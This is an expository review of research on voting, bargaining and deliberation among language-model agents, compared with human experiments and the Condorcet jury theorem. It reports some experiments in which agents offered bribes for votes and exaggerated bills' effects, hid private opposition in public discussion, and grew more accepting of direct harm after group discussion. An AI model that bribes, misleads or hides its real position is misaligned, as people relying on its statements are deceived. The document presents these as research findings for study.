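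Information and stakes also affect how often people compromise. Tyszler and Schram (2013), in *Strategic Voting in Heterogeneous Electorates*, had 204 people vote in groups of twelve over 40 rounds. Each participant had one of the three rankings that produced the majority cycle described earlier. They earned 10 points if their first choice won, 1 if their last choice won, and either 3 or 8 if their second choice won. People voted for their second choice more often when it was worth 8, when they knew the group's preferences and when their favourite had the least support. In a companion experiment where a second choice was worth the same to everyone, information also raised by 22 percentage points the chance that the winner was the option that the most people ranked first. Strategic votes can therefore help a group settle on a popular option.

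Estimates of strategic voting in real elections vary widely. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023) cites studies that classified about 35% of British voters and 63 to 85% of Japanese voters as strategic. These are not rates of false ballots, since a strategic voter will still vote for a favourite who has a good chance of winning.

The voting rule also affects how people vote. Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, found that both best responses and sincere votes were most common under plurality and least common under Borda. *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules* concludes that people vote strategically when the calculation is not too hard, and otherwise use rules of thumb or vote sincerely. Language models may find different calculations hard, so agents may manipulate a rule that people rarely manipulate.

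### Honesty when lying cannot help

Some evidence about honest reporting comes from matching markets, which assign people to places such as schools or jobs. In deferred acceptance, one common procedure, each pupil applies to their first choice. Schools provisionally keep the applicants they rank highest and reject the others, who apply to their next choice. This continues until no rejected pupil has a school left to try. A pupil can never gain by giving a false ranking of schools.

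*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) found that agents reported their preferences truthfully at substantially higher rates than people had in comparable experiments. This was true even under a modified version of deferred acceptance that can reward false reports. Top trading cycles, a procedure that never rewards false reports, did not always produce a higher rate of truthful reports than the modified version.

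The results fit better with agents that are honest by default than with agents that tell the truth because they have worked out that lying could not help. If the agents had reasoned this way, honesty should have been highest under the procedures that never reward a lie, and it was not. Default honesty might be welcome in a delegate agent, but an honest agent could lose out to one whose owner has told it to look for lies that would help.

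### Trading votes for points

A vote can also be insincere because it is part of a deal. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016) describes the classic case, also called logrolling, in which two legislators each support the bill that matters most to the other. Suppose a bill to build a bridge gives the first legislator 5 points but takes 1 from the second and 5 from the third. A bill to build a harbour gives the second legislator 5 points but takes 1 from the first and 5 from the third. If everyone votes sincerely, both bills fail by 2 to 1. If the first two legislators trade votes, both bills pass and each of them gains 4 points. The third loses 10, so the group loses 2 points overall. If the third legislator lost only 1 point on each bill, the same trade would benefit the group.

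Legislators usually keep vote trades secret, which makes them hard to study. A simulation could make them easier to find because it records every vote and message. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents running on ten open models wrote rules for disputes about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each round, every agent proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. An agent whose proposal won got 10 points, and a tied or undecided vote gave 5 points each. All agents could see earlier proposals, votes and scores.

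The researchers compared groups of ten agents, each running a different model, with groups of five agents all running the same model. Because the groups differ in size, an agent voting at random would vote for itself 10% of the time in a group of ten and 20% of the time in a group of five. The table lists these chance rates alongside the results.

| Measure | Ten different models | By chance | Five copies of one model | By chance |
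|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for own proposal | 3 to 44%, depending on the model | 10% | Up to 87% (Llama 2) | 20% |
| Votes returned to a supporter from the previous round | 16% | About 10% | 45% | About 20% |
| Votes for the same agent as in the previous round | 28% | 10% | 57% | 20% |
| Moves into or out of the winning bloc between rounds | 39% | Not known | 36% | Not known |

Hota and Jokinen conclude that mixing models reduces self-voting and tit-for-tat voting. The differences are larger than group size alone would produce with random votes, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of having more rivals. They also report that votes filled 25% of possible links between agents in the same-model groups and 11% in the mixed groups, but group size alone explains this difference. If each agent casts one vote, five agents fill 5 of 20 possible links and ten agents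 fill 10 of 90, whoever they vote for.

The coalition figures are weak evidence about alliances. An agent belonged to the winning bloc if it voted for the winning proposal, so two agents could be in the same bloc without having agreed to vote together. The switching rates were also nearly the same in the two kinds of group, and varied far more within each kind than between them.

The scoring scheme could account for much of the self-voting. If all agents vote for themselves, each gets 5 points. If one proposal wins, its author gets 10 and the others get nothing, an average of 2 points per agent in a group of five and 1 in a group of ten. To earn the most points as a group, every agent would vote for itself in every round. Llama 2's 87% self-voting rate could reflect a good strategy, a preference for its own text or a habit of repeating its last vote. Distinguishing these explanations would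 require a version with different points or none, but Hota and Jokinen used the same scheme throughout. The low self-voting rates in the mixed groups are more surprising, because agents there gave up points.

The evidence for vote trading is weaker still. In the mixed groups, agents returned votes only slightly more often than chance. They might also have supported the same agent twice because they liked its proposals. A more basic problem is that the agents didn't care about any law for its own sake, so they had no favoured laws to trade votes over. If the researchers counted an agent as its own supporter, repeated self-votes would also have raised the figure for returned votes in the same-model groups.

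Onami and colleagues tested a more direct exchange, in which industry groups paid legislators for their votes. A legislator received the money only if it voted as requested. With three of the four models, about 90% of the industry groups made offers. With Llama, about half of the groups that stood to gain from a bill made offers, and almost none of those that stood to lose did.

The money seems to have mattered less than the lobbying messages that came before it. Removing both the messages and the money reversed the outcome of 17% of bills, while removing the messages alone reversed 16%. Some of these reversals may be due to variation between runs. With Qwen, legislators supported a bill about 90% of the time after hearing only from a group that would benefit, and about 30% of the time after hearing only from one that would lose. The groups also exaggerated the bills' effects in their own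 favour, so a false claim could sway votes without any payment. Offers to buy votes also appeared in Emergence World.

### The power to choose the proposal

In the three-voter cycle, whoever chose the order of votes could decide the winner. An agenda setter, the participant who decides which proposal comes to a vote, can have great power even without a cycle. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this in 1978 with a model in which the setter makes one offer and the voters either accept it or keep the status quo.

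Suppose a school board wants the largest budget it can get. The median voter wants a budget of 100 and dislikes a budget more the further it is from 100. If a no vote leaves the budget at 60, this voter will accept anything up to 140, so the board proposes 140. If a no vote would cut the budget to 20, the board can get 180. A worse fallback after a no vote gives the agenda setter more power, because voters will accept a larger budget to avoid it. If the fallback is 100, the board can get nothing extra.

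A committee can limit this power by changing who may propose. *Propose or Vote* (2025) describes a procedure of the same name in which each member must choose between making a proposal and voting. If two members propose, the others vote on which proposal to adopt. In the model, when the number of members is even, the two members in the middle of the range of views propose their own favourites, and one of these wins. A member with extreme views has little to gain by proposing, since the others would choose a more moderate proposal.

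In Onami and colleagues' simulated parliament, committee chairs controlled the agenda and could shrink, expand or kill a bill. Chairs running on gpt-oss-20b killed 28% of bills, compared with 2% for chairs running on Llama. Removing the committees reversed the final outcome of 18% of bills. But the researchers told the chairs to pursue the committee's combined interests, plus any contributions, so these results do not show how agents use the power for themselves.

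### Offers that a voter was bound to reject

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested self-interested agenda setters. Three agents represented different groups, each with instructions to get the best payoff for its own. One of them, the requester, publicly asked for a plan. Another, the proposer, then chose the only offer that would go to a vote. All three agents voted, and if the offer failed, every group received a fallback payoff. One game had these payoffs:

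| Plan | Proposer | Requester | Third group | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Alternative compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

This game required unanimity, so the requester's no vote defeated the proposer's offer and everyone received the fallback. The offer would have been clever under majority rule. The proposer and the third group both stood to gain from it, so it would have passed by 2 to 1, and the requester would have received 33 instead of 42.

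A proposer that thought ahead would have chosen the alternative compromise, as Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts. That would have given it 57, the most it could get from a plan that benefits everyone. The proposer instead asked for 77 and ended up with 41. Someone who saw only the votes might blame the requester for blocking a deal, even though the requester had asked for a plan that would have made all three better off.

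The rejected plan had the highest total, 181 points against 169 for the requested plan. If the game had allowed side payments, the proposer could have given the requester 10 of its 77 points. The requester would then have had 43, one more than under the fallback, and the proposer would have kept 67. Buying a vote would have benefited everyone here, unlike the trade over the bridge and the harbour.

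In an earlier experiment, Ali compared majority rule with unanimity using GPT-4.1. Ali ran the 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted twice under each rule, once with the messages between agents visible and once without. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. Unanimity protected groups from losses mainly because they usually reached no deal, even though every game included a plan that would have helped all three groups.

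Ali next tested whether proposers were failing to work out which plans could pass. In 60 new games under unanimity, now with Qwen3-Next-80B, two copies of the proposer received the same payoffs, the same request and the same reminder that an offer needed three yes votes. One copy also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, as in the last column of the table. The copy without these counts reached a deal good for everyone in 6 games, and the copy with them did so in 31. In 26 games only the copy with the counts reached such a deal, and in one game only the copy without them did. The estimated increase is 41.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.8 to 58.5).

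In an earlier set of 60 games, such deals rose from 1 to 37 when the proposer saw the counts, but that proposer had also received an extra reminder about the three votes. Because both copies received the reminder in the later experiment, its results show that the counts had an effect of their own.

Even with the counts, proposers did little better than chance. They offered a plan that benefited everyone in 31 of 60 games, or 52%, and choosing at random would have done so half the time, because two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone. Without the counts, the rate was 10%, far below chance, presumably because proposers were drawn to the plan with the highest payoff for themselves. Only 14 proposers with the counts, and two without, chose the compromise that was best for themselves. The other successful offers gave the requester the plan it had asked for. Ali notes that a proposer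 could succeed by picking any plan marked with a 3, without thinking about how the others would vote.

The voters made no such mistakes. They approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the requester rejected all 83 that would have reduced its group's points. This is not very surprising, because each voter saw its own payoff next to the fallback, and Ali had chosen a model that passed a test of such decisions. An assembly of agents that vote sensibly can still miss good deals if the agent that controls the agenda never offers them.

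Automatically putting the requester's plan to a vote is a simple change that might work better than the counts. In all 60 games, the requester asked for a plan that benefited everyone, so every group would have had the chance to approve one. Ali did not test this change, and requesters might ask for more if they knew their request would go straight to a vote.

Human groups also have trouble with unanimity. Ali cites three-person bargaining experiments by Tremewan and Vanberg (2018), in which unanimity could delay agreement and the procedure for making offers could change who benefited. The agents' problem was more severe because each game allowed only one final offer, so rejecting a greedy proposal led straight to the fallback. Human groups can often wait for a better proposal. The same model also played all three roles, so the results do not show how a proposer would treat agents running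 on other models.

### Same agents, different rules

Ali changed the voting threshold and the information that proposers saw. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) changed the whole procedure but kept the participants and their payoffs the same. The setting was a market with four buyers, who valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers, whose costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. Together they could gain at most 120 points per period, from three trades.

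In a call market, all agents submit sealed prices and software matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. The call market produced 88.6% of the possible gains, compared with 56.4% when the software paired buyers and sellers at random and each pair had to agree on a price. Three other procedures produced results between these two.

Here, unlike in Ali's games, the side that made the offers got the smaller share. When sellers posted prices and buyers could only accept or refuse, the buyers received 83.7% of the gains. When buyers posted the prices, they received 14.3%. Competition may explain the difference from Ali's games, since a seller who asks too much can lose the sale to another seller, while Ali's proposer had no rival. A committee that lets several agents submit competing proposals might therefore get more generous offers than one with a single agenda setter.

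The best procedure also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved all the possible gains in the call market and 81% in paired bargaining, but only 35% in a continuous auction, where agents arrive one at a time and can accept a standing offer or post their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81% in the continuous auction but only 33% in paired bargaining. A researcher who tested only one of these procedures would have reached the wrong conclusion about which model trades better.

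## What changes when agents deliberate before voting

Ali's bargaining agents exchanged messages before they voted, but each agent's payoffs were fixed, so it had no reason to change its mind about which plan was best for it. In deliberation, participants discuss reasons for and against the options and may revise their preferences before voting. A realistic simulation would need agents that start with the opinions of the people they represent and react to each other roughly as people do.

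### What discussion does to human groups

A deliberative poll estimates what people would think about an issue if they knew more about it and had discussed it, whereas an ordinary poll records what they think now. Researchers interview a random sample of the public, send balanced briefing material to those who agree to take part, and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups with a neutral moderator, put questions to experts who disagree, and then answer the original questions again.

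A change between the first and last answers could come from the reading or from casual conversation rather than the formal sessions. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, separated these influences in a 2002 poll of 133 people on two local issues around New Haven, Connecticut. A random half first discussed the airport's future, while the others discussed whether towns should share tax revenue. Everyone then filled in the questionnaire before the groups swapped topics. By then, all of them had received the same briefing material, but only half had discussed each issue, so a clear difference between the halves had to come from the sessions. The sessions accounted for much of the change in opinion on one issue but not the other. Farrar and colleagues suggest that deliberation has more effect on less prominent issues.

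The size of the change depends on whether undecided people are counted. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that among panel members who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they received information and 59.2% after a three-day session. Over the same period, the undecided share fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. Supporters therefore grew from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel and opponents from about 28% to 39%, even though the balance between the two sides hardly changed.

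Discussion can also make majority voting work better without producing agreement. Social choice theorists call preferences single-peaked when they fit along one line, which is Black's condition for ruling out majority cycles. If every ballot must also fit the line, no voter can gain by casting a false ballot under majority voting. The false ballot C, A, B that helped a voter under Copeland's rule puts the middle option last, so an organiser who enforced this requirement would have rejected it.

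In a large group, no single line will fit everyone's rankings, so *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) measures the largest share of participants whose rankings fit the same line. The nine voters in the earlier example score 1. The three voters in the majority cycle score 2/3 because any line fits only two of them. This is the lowest possible score with three options.

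List and colleagues found that this score rose after deliberative polls, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement on what to do did not generally increase. One explanation is that participants learn to see the options in the same terms. In a discussion of energy, they may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is somewhere in between. People who care most about cost will still disagree with those who care most about clean air, but neither group will rank gas last. Participants could also raise the score by copying the rankings of politicians they support. That would require less learning, so the larger rise among effective deliberators suggests that copying isn't the whole explanation.

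Some discussions instead push a group towards a more extreme version of the view it already favoured, which psychologists call group polarisation. In a classic experiment by Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni, people rated their opinions, discussed them until they agreed, and then rated them again. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with agents in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*.

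Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical*, argues that deliberation can reduce polarisation, although he is a leading advocate of deliberative polls and so not a neutral judge. His claim is compatible with group polarisation, in which a group that already leans one way shifts further in that direction, because political polarisation usually means the distance between opposing camps. The format may also matter, since deliberative polls mix people with different views at random and their moderators do not push for consensus, whereas Moscovici and Zavalloni's groups had to agree.

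### Opinions before the debate

Jang and colleagues tested whether agents could stand in for the Korean public. They used 640 personas balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a short life story. Each agent chose between two positions on eight questions from national surveys about the environment and the low birth rate. The six models included GPT-6-sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 and Claude-Haiku-5.5, all with reasoning mode switched off.

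The share of agents choosing a position differed from the share of human survey respondents choosing it by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-6-sol's agents were often nearly unanimous. Almost all of them preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of respondents. Only 11% preferred tax breaks for families to cash support, compared with 56% of respondents.

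The gap remained when GPT-6-sol's agents answered the original questionnaire, which offered between five and nine options, so the two-option format probably didn't cause it. On the seven comparable questions, the gap was 31 points, slightly more than the 29 points with two options. The agents also agreed with each other much more often than people did. Two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices on the questionnaire 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two people matched in the same way.

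GPT-6-sol's average gap was 41 points with no persona and 30 with four demographic facts, but adding the life story did not reduce it further (31 points). The agents also did not reliably reproduce which groups were more supportive of a position. In 110 comparisons between groups, such as older and younger people, GPT-6-sol's agents matched the direction of the human difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times.

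### Agents that changed sides alone

Next, Jang and colleagues put the agents in rooms of six, with three on each side of a question. The agents spoke once per round for three rounds, each seeing everything said so far, and privately reported their position after each round. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. Because the rooms started evenly split, 50% can mean that everyone on one side switched.

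Jang and colleagues tested whether persuasion explained these changes by running the same agents in a "sealed monologue", in which each agent wrote the same number of turns but saw only its own. An agent that changes sides in this condition cannot have been responding to another agent's argument. The control separates the effect of discussion from that of everything else that happens between the first and last answers, roughly as the New Haven design did for human debates.

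The table shows GPT-6-sol's results on the seven questions with enough agents on both sides. Support for the first position started at 50%, and the agent columns show the share of agents backing it after three rounds.

| First position against second | After debate | After monologue | People in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 95% | 95% | 68% |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 42% | 33% | 54% |
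| Flood and heat protection before renewable energy | 99% | 100% | 70% |
| Renewable technology before recycling technology | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| More childcare support before better schooling | 93% | 97% | 58% |
| Tax benefits before cash support | 1% | 1% | 56% |
| Easier housing loans before special access to new housing | 95% | 93% | 53% |

For five of the six models, the debate and the monologue ended with nearly the same split between the two sides, differing by less than half an agent per room on average. The difference may have been slightly larger for Qwen-3.8-flash. The final splits were usually far from public opinion. Even rooms that began with all six agents on one side often ended close to rooms that began with all six on the other.

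Other agents had some influence on an agent's position. Individual rooms differed more between debate and monologue than between two runs of the same monologue, especially on penalties for polluters, the one question that had divided GPT-6-sol's agents in the survey. But most of the shift seems to come from writing about the topic, which may move an agent towards the position its model usually favours. When agents answered the survey again without writing anything, 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers changed, though the rooms stayed close to an even split.

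One line in the first prompt reminding the agents of their position stopped most of this drift. With the reminder, 0 to 15% of agents changed side, depending on the model, compared with 40 to 49% without it. The agents' own earlier arguments also seem to have kept them from changing side. In one test, GPT-6-sol agents that had opened by arguing for their side never left it. When the researchers hid an agent's own turns before asking for its position, 47% changed side, but hiding the turns of another agent on the same side had no effect. Whether a simulated electorate looks open-minded or stubborn can therefore depend on one line of the prompt.

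A reader of the transcripts would not notice the problem. Two other models scored the debates on standard measures of discussion quality, such as whether speakers justified their views and responded to specific points. Debates in which no agent changed side scored at least as high on nearly every measure as debates in which 47% did. The scores are uncertain, since two human coders agreed only weakly on how well the agents justified their views.

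### A test against a real deliberative poll

Fictional personas might be a poor basis for a simulation, so Jang and colleagues also built agents from the records of 498 real respondents to the first Shin-Kori survey. Each profile gave the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's arguments, answered again and then debated in groups of six. The table gives the share in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side.

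| | At the start | After information | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

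The real panel backed the reactors, but the agents on every model opposed them after debating. Two models came close to the panel after reading the summaries, but only because they started too favourable and then moved in the opposite direction from the panel's members.

Part of the mismatch may come from the materials. The agents read the researchers' own summaries, of about 340 Korean characters per side, while the real panel had study materials, expert presentations and three days together. But the materials cannot explain the initial differences, because the agents had not read anything yet. Memory of the real result doesn't explain the mismatch well either. All six models had learned that the panel supported construction, yet their agents ended up against it, and giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel.

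The agents did better at predicting which groups were more supportive. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than 5 points, the agents ordered them correctly in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. The profiles in this test included party affiliation, which may predict views on nuclear power better than age or region predicts views on childcare policy.

Jang and colleagues then gave the agents an argument against their current position and varied only its stated source. Among GPT-6-sol agents, 93% switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own last turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. On all six models, agents were less likely to switch for another participant than for an unnamed source. This is a serious weakness in a simulation of deliberation, where most of the arguments come from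 other participants.

Jang and colleagues conclude that simulated debates are better for finding arguments than for representing a public. GPT-6-sol's agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 by the end, and 76% gave reasons for both sides. A city preparing a real debate could use a list of the agents' reasons to check whether its briefing material leaves anything out. But the researchers had no record of the arguments real Koreans made, so they could not test whether the agents would find the ones that matter to people.

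### Agent groups compared with human groups

Agents may be better at predicting how a change in a situation affects a group than at predicting what the group thinks. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated three foreign-policy experiments with a GPT-4o agent in place of each human participant. In one, people took more risks when a policy's results were described as lives lost rather than lives saved. Some groups discussed the problem as equals, while in others a leader decided after hearing from advisers. The effect was in the same direction for agents and people in five of the six combinations of experiment and group type.

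Random guesses would match at least five of six directions about 11% of the time, so the match is modest evidence. In the original human experiments, discussion had no significant effect on the biases, so a simulation could get the group results right by reproducing how individuals react to the wording, even if its discussions were unrealistic. On two of the three tasks, the agents' final answers were closer together than people's.

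Agents also converge sooner than people. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human text chats with agent groups on a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Human chats averaged 28 turns, while the averages for different agent groups ranged from 5 to 13. When only one member had chosen a card at the start, people almost always brought it up, but agents often never mentioned it. Agents' answers also followed those of the other members more closely than people's did.

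That seems to conflict with Jang and colleagues' results, in which agents discounted their peers. The tasks may explain the difference. In a puzzle with a correct answer, several matching answers are good evidence that the answer is right, whereas on a policy question one participant's argument may carry little weight against the model's usual position. The puzzle agents ran on four small open models, and some groups used only one of them. Agents running on the same model could also reach the same answer independently, which would look like following the group.

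In another experiment, agents changed their choices more often than people did, even though nobody could speak. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) used a game in which each player submits a number and the group tries to reach a hidden total. Suppose three players need 60 and their numbers add up to 90. If each is told "too high by 30" and subtracts 30, the total falls to 0, so the group does better if some players keep their numbers the same.

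People seem to discover this. In groups of 10 to 17 players with numerical feedback, 19% of people kept the same number for an entire game, but no agent did so in any condition. On average, human groups corrected about 77% of the error in each round, while agent groups corrected 139% and so tended to overshoot. People also got faster over repeated games, while agents hardly improved. The agents ran on older models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, and training can change how often a model switches numbers. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, kept its number more often after training that rewarded it for doing so.

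### Compromise instead of polarisation

In Liu and colleagues' version of the group polarisation experiment, four agents began with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3. Their average was 1.5, so polarisation would have moved them towards 3. Instead, the average fell by only 0.09 points across 24 runs. In 21 of those runs, the final average was between 1 and 2.

The researchers then added single sentences to the agents' profiles. One said that the agent would rather give its real opinion than end up in the middle. This made the groups talk two and a half times as much but did not make their opinions more extreme. The only sentence with a clear effect on opinions said that the agent did not want to hold up the group, and it lowered the average by 0.23 points.

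The earlier paper *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) found that opinions became more extreme after discussion. Over five rounds in a simulated online forum, agents on small and mid-sized models moved towards supporting the proposal. These agents did not have to agree, whereas Liu and colleagues' agents did, which may have led them to compromise. But the requirement to agree cannot explain why agents differ from people, because Moscovici and Zavalloni's groups also had to agree and still became more extreme. The forum agents may also have drifted towards the answer their model favoured, as Jang and colleagues' agents did in monologues.

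### Conformity and the lone dissenter

Conformity is easiest to measure when the majority is wrong. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) gave 12 open models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed participants. The models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials. In Solomon Asch's experiments, where people compared the lengths of lines, participants went along with a wrong majority in about 32% of trials.

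Conformity also depended on who made up the majority. It rose to 16.7% on average when labels placed the seven participants in the model's own group, and fell to 7.6% when labels placed them in another group. In a comparable human experiment from 1990, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the person's own group and fell to 8% when it belonged to another.

A shared model identity had a similar effect. The rate was 16.4% when the prompt described the others as members of the model's own family and 6.9% when it described them as GPT models. Only the fall to 6.9% was statistically significant. Arbitrary colour labels had at least as large an effect, with rates of 16.4% for a model's own colour group and 4.2% for the other colour. The experiment therefore shows how models react to a label. Agents that actually run on the same model may also share the same mistakes before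 deliberation begins.

For people, a single ally who gives the right answer greatly weakens the pressure to conform. In Asch's experiments, it cut the rate from about 32% to 5.5%. The models reacted differently:

| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the model's own group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

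An ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When an outsider contradicted the model's own group, the model became more likely to adopt the group's wrong answer. In an assembly of agents from several companies, a correct objection could therefore backfire if agents can see which model made it.

Asking the models to reason step by step cut conformity to an unlabelled majority from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group labels. Lin and colleagues also found less conformity in models built for reasoning. Jang and colleagues switched reasoning off, so their agents might have drifted less with reasoning on.

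Agents can also hide an opinion without giving it up. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), 20 agents discussed a policy such as a compulsory return to the office. The prompts told 16 of them to oppose it privately, and 64 to 94% of these opponents did not oppose it in public, depending on the model. The prompts also told them they wanted to fit in and suggested most others supported the policy. Without those instructions, the figure was still 52 to 92%.

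The experiments define conformity so differently that one cannot rank their results:

| Experiment | What counted as conforming | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Soffer and colleagues | Adopting a wrong answer given by seven others | 13% |
| Lin and colleagues | Moving towards the majority, out of all chances to change position | Mostly 10 to 20%, but 3% for o1-mini |
| Jang and colleagues | Switching sides after one argument from another participant | 10 to 57% |
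| YS | Saying anything in public that was not opposition | 64 to 94% |

The last definition is the loosest because it counts a neutral remark as conforming. Even so, private ballots measure support for a law better than the agents' speeches, which could lead a researcher to badly overestimate that support.

YS also tested whether one dissenter could get others to voice hidden opposition. An agent announced that it had serious concerns and asked whether it was the only one. Public opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of the discussions with seven of the eight models, and in 48% with GPT-4o. YS contrasts this with human societies, where hidden dissent sometimes surfaces suddenly. But some of the human evidence comes from telling people what the majority privately thinks, which is much stronger information than one person's complaint.

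### Group discussion and harm for the greater good

Discussion can also change what agents consider acceptable. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit more people. Agents rated the harmful act from 1 to 7, either alone or after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of themselves.

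Groups rated direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, as more acceptable than single agents did. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups. All six models showed the effect, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Ratings of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save several, did not change significantly. The law that would have removed Alex from the lake raises a similar conflict, so discussing such a law first might make agents more willing to pass it.

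Studies of people have found opposite effects. Keshmirian and colleagues cite three in which groups accepted harm for the greater good more readily than individuals did. One of the three attributed the difference to groups giving more weight to consequences. But *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, a study of people in what it calls an interdependent culture, found that the share of judgments accepting such harm fell from 52.9% when people answered intuitively to 43.7% after they had thought alone and 37.0% after group discussion. It is therefore unclear whether an increase among agents resembles how people behave.

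It is also unclear why the agents shifted. Keshmirian and colleagues used a questionnaire that measures equal concern for everyone separately from willingness to harm someone for a good end. They report that equal concern rose in groups overall. But in their figures for individual models, equal concern fell in all three models where it changed significantly, while willingness to harm rose in five of six. If the signs in those figures are reversed, equal concern did rise, but willingness to harm fell in those same five models, which would be hard to reconcile with the main result.

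Part of the shift may come from the prompt, which told the agents to work towards a shared judgment and to reconsider their position if warranted, or from how much they wrote. Agents in groups wrote far more about each dilemma than those who judged it alone, and in Jang and colleagues' debates, writing by itself was enough to change many agents' positions. Having single agents write for six rounds without seeing anyone else's turns would show how much of the shift comes from the discussion.

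## When a majority of agents is right

Some group decisions have a correct answer, such as whether a program contains a certain bug. Organisations increasingly use panels of language models to check facts, review code and grade other models' work, and researchers can compare the panels' votes with the correct answers.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785, Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting a majority. In the version in *Bridging Dependence* (2026), an odd number of voters choose between two answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, which is greater than one half. Voters also err independently, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

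For n voters, the chance that the majority is right is

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right. Suppose three voters are each right 70% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. With nine such voters, that probability rises to about 0.90.

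Voting amplifies incompetence in the same way. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote among nine is right 27% of the time.

Voters can divide even when the theorem's conditions hold. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated that with 20 independent voters who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in over 99.999% of votes. Yet in about 61% of votes, each side has at least two supporters. A narrower majority is less likely to be right. With 14 voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. A vote of 2 to 0 would be equally strong evidence, because under these assumptions only the difference between the two sides counts.

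### When voters make the same mistakes

Language models often violate the independence assumption. To measure this, researchers give several models the same questions, mark each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and calculate the correlation ρ between two models' marks. ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models always err on the same questions. Two models that are each wrong on 30% of questions are both wrong on 9% if their errors are independent, and on 18% if ρ is 0.44.

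A formula from survey statistics converts n correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones, called the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For nine voters with an average correlation of 0.44, this gives 9 / 4.52, or about 2.

The formula is based on how much the share of wrong votes varies from question to question. Shared mistakes do not average out as a group grows, so the effective number of votes never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between voters' mistakes. When ρ is 0.44, the limit is about 2.3, and a hundred voters count as 2.24. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that even when ρ is 0.1, a thousand voters count as only about ten.

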